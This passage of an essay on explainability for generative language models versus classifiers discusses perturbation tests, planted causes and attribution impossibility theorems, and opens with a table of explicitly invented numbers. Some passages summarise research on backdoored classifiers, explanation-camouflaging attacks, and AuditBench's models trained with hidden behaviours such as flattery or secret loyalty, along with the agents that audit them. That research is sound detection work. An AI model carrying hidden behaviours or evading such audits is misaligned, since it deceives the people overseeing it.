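These invented numbers show one plausible pattern:

| Measure | One word, most probable | One word, sampled | Letter, most probable | Letter, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation score, 20 runs | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation score, 400 runs | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Stability, 400 runs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Improvement in prediction, 400 runs | 30% | 29% | 17% | 16% |

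With 20 runs, sampling lowers the perturbation score by 0.14 for single words and 0.21 for letters, but with 400 runs it lowers both by only 0.01. Nearly all of the drop at 20 runs was therefore noise, and the larger drop for letters is not evidence that chance makes them especially hard to explain.

The effect of length might remain, with letters scoring 0.09 lower on the perturbation curve and their explanations helping people much less with prediction. That result would count against the extension view, at least for explanations of a single property. The next step would be to give readers of the letters a second explanation made with shared methods, such as one showing which earlier sentence led to the decision. If the improvement in prediction then rose from 17% to 28%, the results would favour the mixed view.

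If every method on the published list left the improvement near 17%, the separate-framework view would gain some support. But the length of the output alone could be the cause. Researchers could check by asking the same model for a list of 200 fixed labels, which is long but not open-ended.

The extension view would have the most support if the perturbation scores in all four conditions were close, say within 0.05 of each other, once the noise was removed. The strongest evidence for a separate framework would be equal perturbation scores along with explanations that helped people predict one-word answers but not letters. The explanations of the letters would then be faithful by the old standard but still leave out what people needed. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would have to rule out a simpler cause, such as a confusing display.

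### Carrying methods back to classifiers

A second test is to take methods built for generators and apply them to classifiers. If a method works equally well on classifiers, its success with generators is not evidence for a separate theory. Researchers have already tried this with sparse autoencoders, which they used on language models and then applied to an image classifier.

Other methods reduce to familiar ones when the output is a single label, as the log-probability formula in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* does. CAGE, which traces influence through earlier output, would have only one row in its table and would return its initial scores.

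*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) is a less clear case. Liu and Zou studied classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a label chosen by an attacker. Their method asks the classifier for a short reason along with each label and measures whether that reason is still grounded in the input. It outperformed every other detector they compared, across two models, five datasets and four common kinds of attack, though attacks designed to camouflage the explanation remained a problem. The method uses written reasoning to examine classification, but this was possible only because the classifiers were themselves language models.

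A method that answers an important question about generated outputs and has no meaningful version for any classifier would be stronger evidence for a separate framework.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also plant a cause in a model and see which methods find it. This is an established way to test explanations of classifiers. *xaitimesynth* (2026), for example, is a software package that creates artificial time series whose classes differ only in one known stretch. Critics object that a model may not have learned the planted feature. The usual reply is that an accurate model probably relies on that feature if nothing else in the data indicates the class.

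Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals helped with only some models.

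Such results depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same behaviours in small models, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and they usually did much worse on models that had learned a behaviour from another model's answers.

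The behaviour may also be missing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 models from AuditBench. Only seven passed, which required a model to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

Planted causes may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues found that internal tools gave them no advantage on natural behaviour, though the same tools had helped in earlier studies of planted behaviour. They suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, whereas natural behaviour depends on an ordinary-looking feature of the prompt.

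Researchers could test the three views by planting one cause in a model and varying the form of its output. For instance, they could train the bank's model so that mentioning a Tuesday raises the chance of a refund from 20% to 80%, both in one-word answers and in letters. They would confirm that the effect is equally strong in both, repeat the experiment with several training methods, and count how often each explanation method ranks the Tuesday sentence first. Similar success rates for one-word answers and letters would support the extension view. If a method found the cause for one-word answers but missed it for letters, the problem would come from the output.

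Researchers could also plant a rule that is possible only when a model produces its output in sequence, such as that letters opening with an apology always end with a refund. Methods that score only the prompt should miss this rule, while methods that also score earlier output should find it.

### Could a question resist reduction?

A mathematical proof might settle more than an experiment if it showed that some question about generated outputs cannot be restated as a question about a numerical function. Averages of scored properties, such as the probability of an apology, can capture everything in the model's output probabilities, so the answer to such a question would have to depend on something other than those probabilities.

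For example, the two samplers that produced apologies had the same probabilities but differed in whether a letter containing an apology would still have contained one if the prompt had been changed. The answer for a particular letter therefore can't be computed from the probabilities alone.

This gives little support to a separate framework. The question becomes an ordinary one if the sampler's random numbers are counted as part of the input, and the same question arises for a classifier that draws its labels at random.

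People can encode any question with a definite answer as a number, so a useful test should measure whether a short explanation is enough. Suppose a letter has 300 yes-or-no properties that vary independently, and a reader may ask how the model will set any of them. An explanation of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b cases, so an explanation that always gives the right answer needs at least 300 bits. This argument distinguishes letters from single labels, but it applies equally to an image segmentation map with 300 independent regions.

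### No agreed standard, even for classifiers

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls the evaluation of attribution for open-ended text "inherently ill-posed" because nobody knows the true explanation. The same problem exists for classifiers, and it is the main obstacle to all of these tests. An experiment can't show that generated text needs a different standard of correctness until someone defines the standard for classifiers.

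*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts a target Y from two features, X₁ and X₂. X₂ has no statistical connection to Y, but it distorts X₁, so that X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. Age could play the role of X₂ in a medical model. If a disease affects blood pressure and is equally common at every age, the model may still need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

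Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, so X₁ is −2 and the model's output is −2 + 3 = 1. If X₂ rises to 4 in the real world, X₁ falls to −3 and the output is still 1. If someone changes only the number entered for X₂, the output becomes 2. Whether X₂ matters to the output therefore depends on whether the change happens in the real world or only in the model's input.

LIME, SHAP and several other methods give features such as X₂ a non-zero score. These scores pass erasure tests because removing X₂ makes the model less accurate. Haufe and colleagues argue that such scores mislead a doctor who wants to know which features are related to the disease. They propose that a feature should receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target.

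*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the true label from the features that influence the model. It evaluates explanations against the model's behaviour and reports significant limitations in nine widely used methods. Its benchmark defines a part's true importance as the drop in the model's output when that part is missing. This definition is also a choice. In the earlier loan example, it gives income 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and debt 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, whereas the Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.2.

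*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tests training-data attribution methods on artificial data with a recorded origin and reports that different standards can rank the methods differently. Classifiers already require several standards, so finding that letters do too would not distinguish letters from classifiers.

### Limits that attribution already had

Some failures of attribution are mathematically unavoidable, whether or not the model is generative. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

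For a model with one feature, completeness leaves only one possible score, the output minus the baseline average. Suppose two models both output 5 for an applicant's income and both average 5 over the baseline. Both give income a score of zero, yet one model may respond sharply to a small rise in income while the other does not respond at all. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models such as neural networks, no one can use these scores to tell such cases apart with a guarantee better than random guessing:

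specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In a test of whether a model responds to a feature, sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of correctly identifying a model that does, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly identifying one that does not.

In experiments with classifiers and similar models on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly performed close to chance at two such tasks. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. In one of their examples, which has ten features, a reliable answer takes roughly 20,000 runs.

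The theorem applies to features that can vary continuously or at least take more than a few values, so it does not directly cover sentences that are either present or absent. But it shows why a classifier condition is necessary. If SHAP poorly describes how a small change would affect a letter, the cause may be a weakness that SHAP already had when explaining labels.

A second result affects the stability measure. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If two features carry the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and the next on the second. The ranking then has to change to stay faithful or report a tie to stay stable. A similar problem could arise when a complaint is reworded,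 rather than a model retrained, if two sentences mention the same delay. Low stability would then accurately describe the model, so the four-condition experiment should allow ties and should not treat stability as proof of correctness.

### What depends on how one defines the field

Experiments can show whether sampling noise explains a gap, whether longer outputs reduce faithfulness, and whether a method finds a planted cause, but not how much a theory has to change before it becomes a new one.

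Nguyen's own proposal, for example, is compatible with both views. It requires every attribution to specify five things: the score, what stays fixed, the output, the process that produced it, and the features that can receive credit. A classifier is the simplest case, with one output and nothing held fixed. For Nguyen, the extra choices that language models require are a reason not to treat them as a straightforward extension. Someone who holds the extension view could use the same five items as a single framework for both kinds of system. Both sides would calculate the same scores and accept the same tests, so no experimental result could favour one description over the other.
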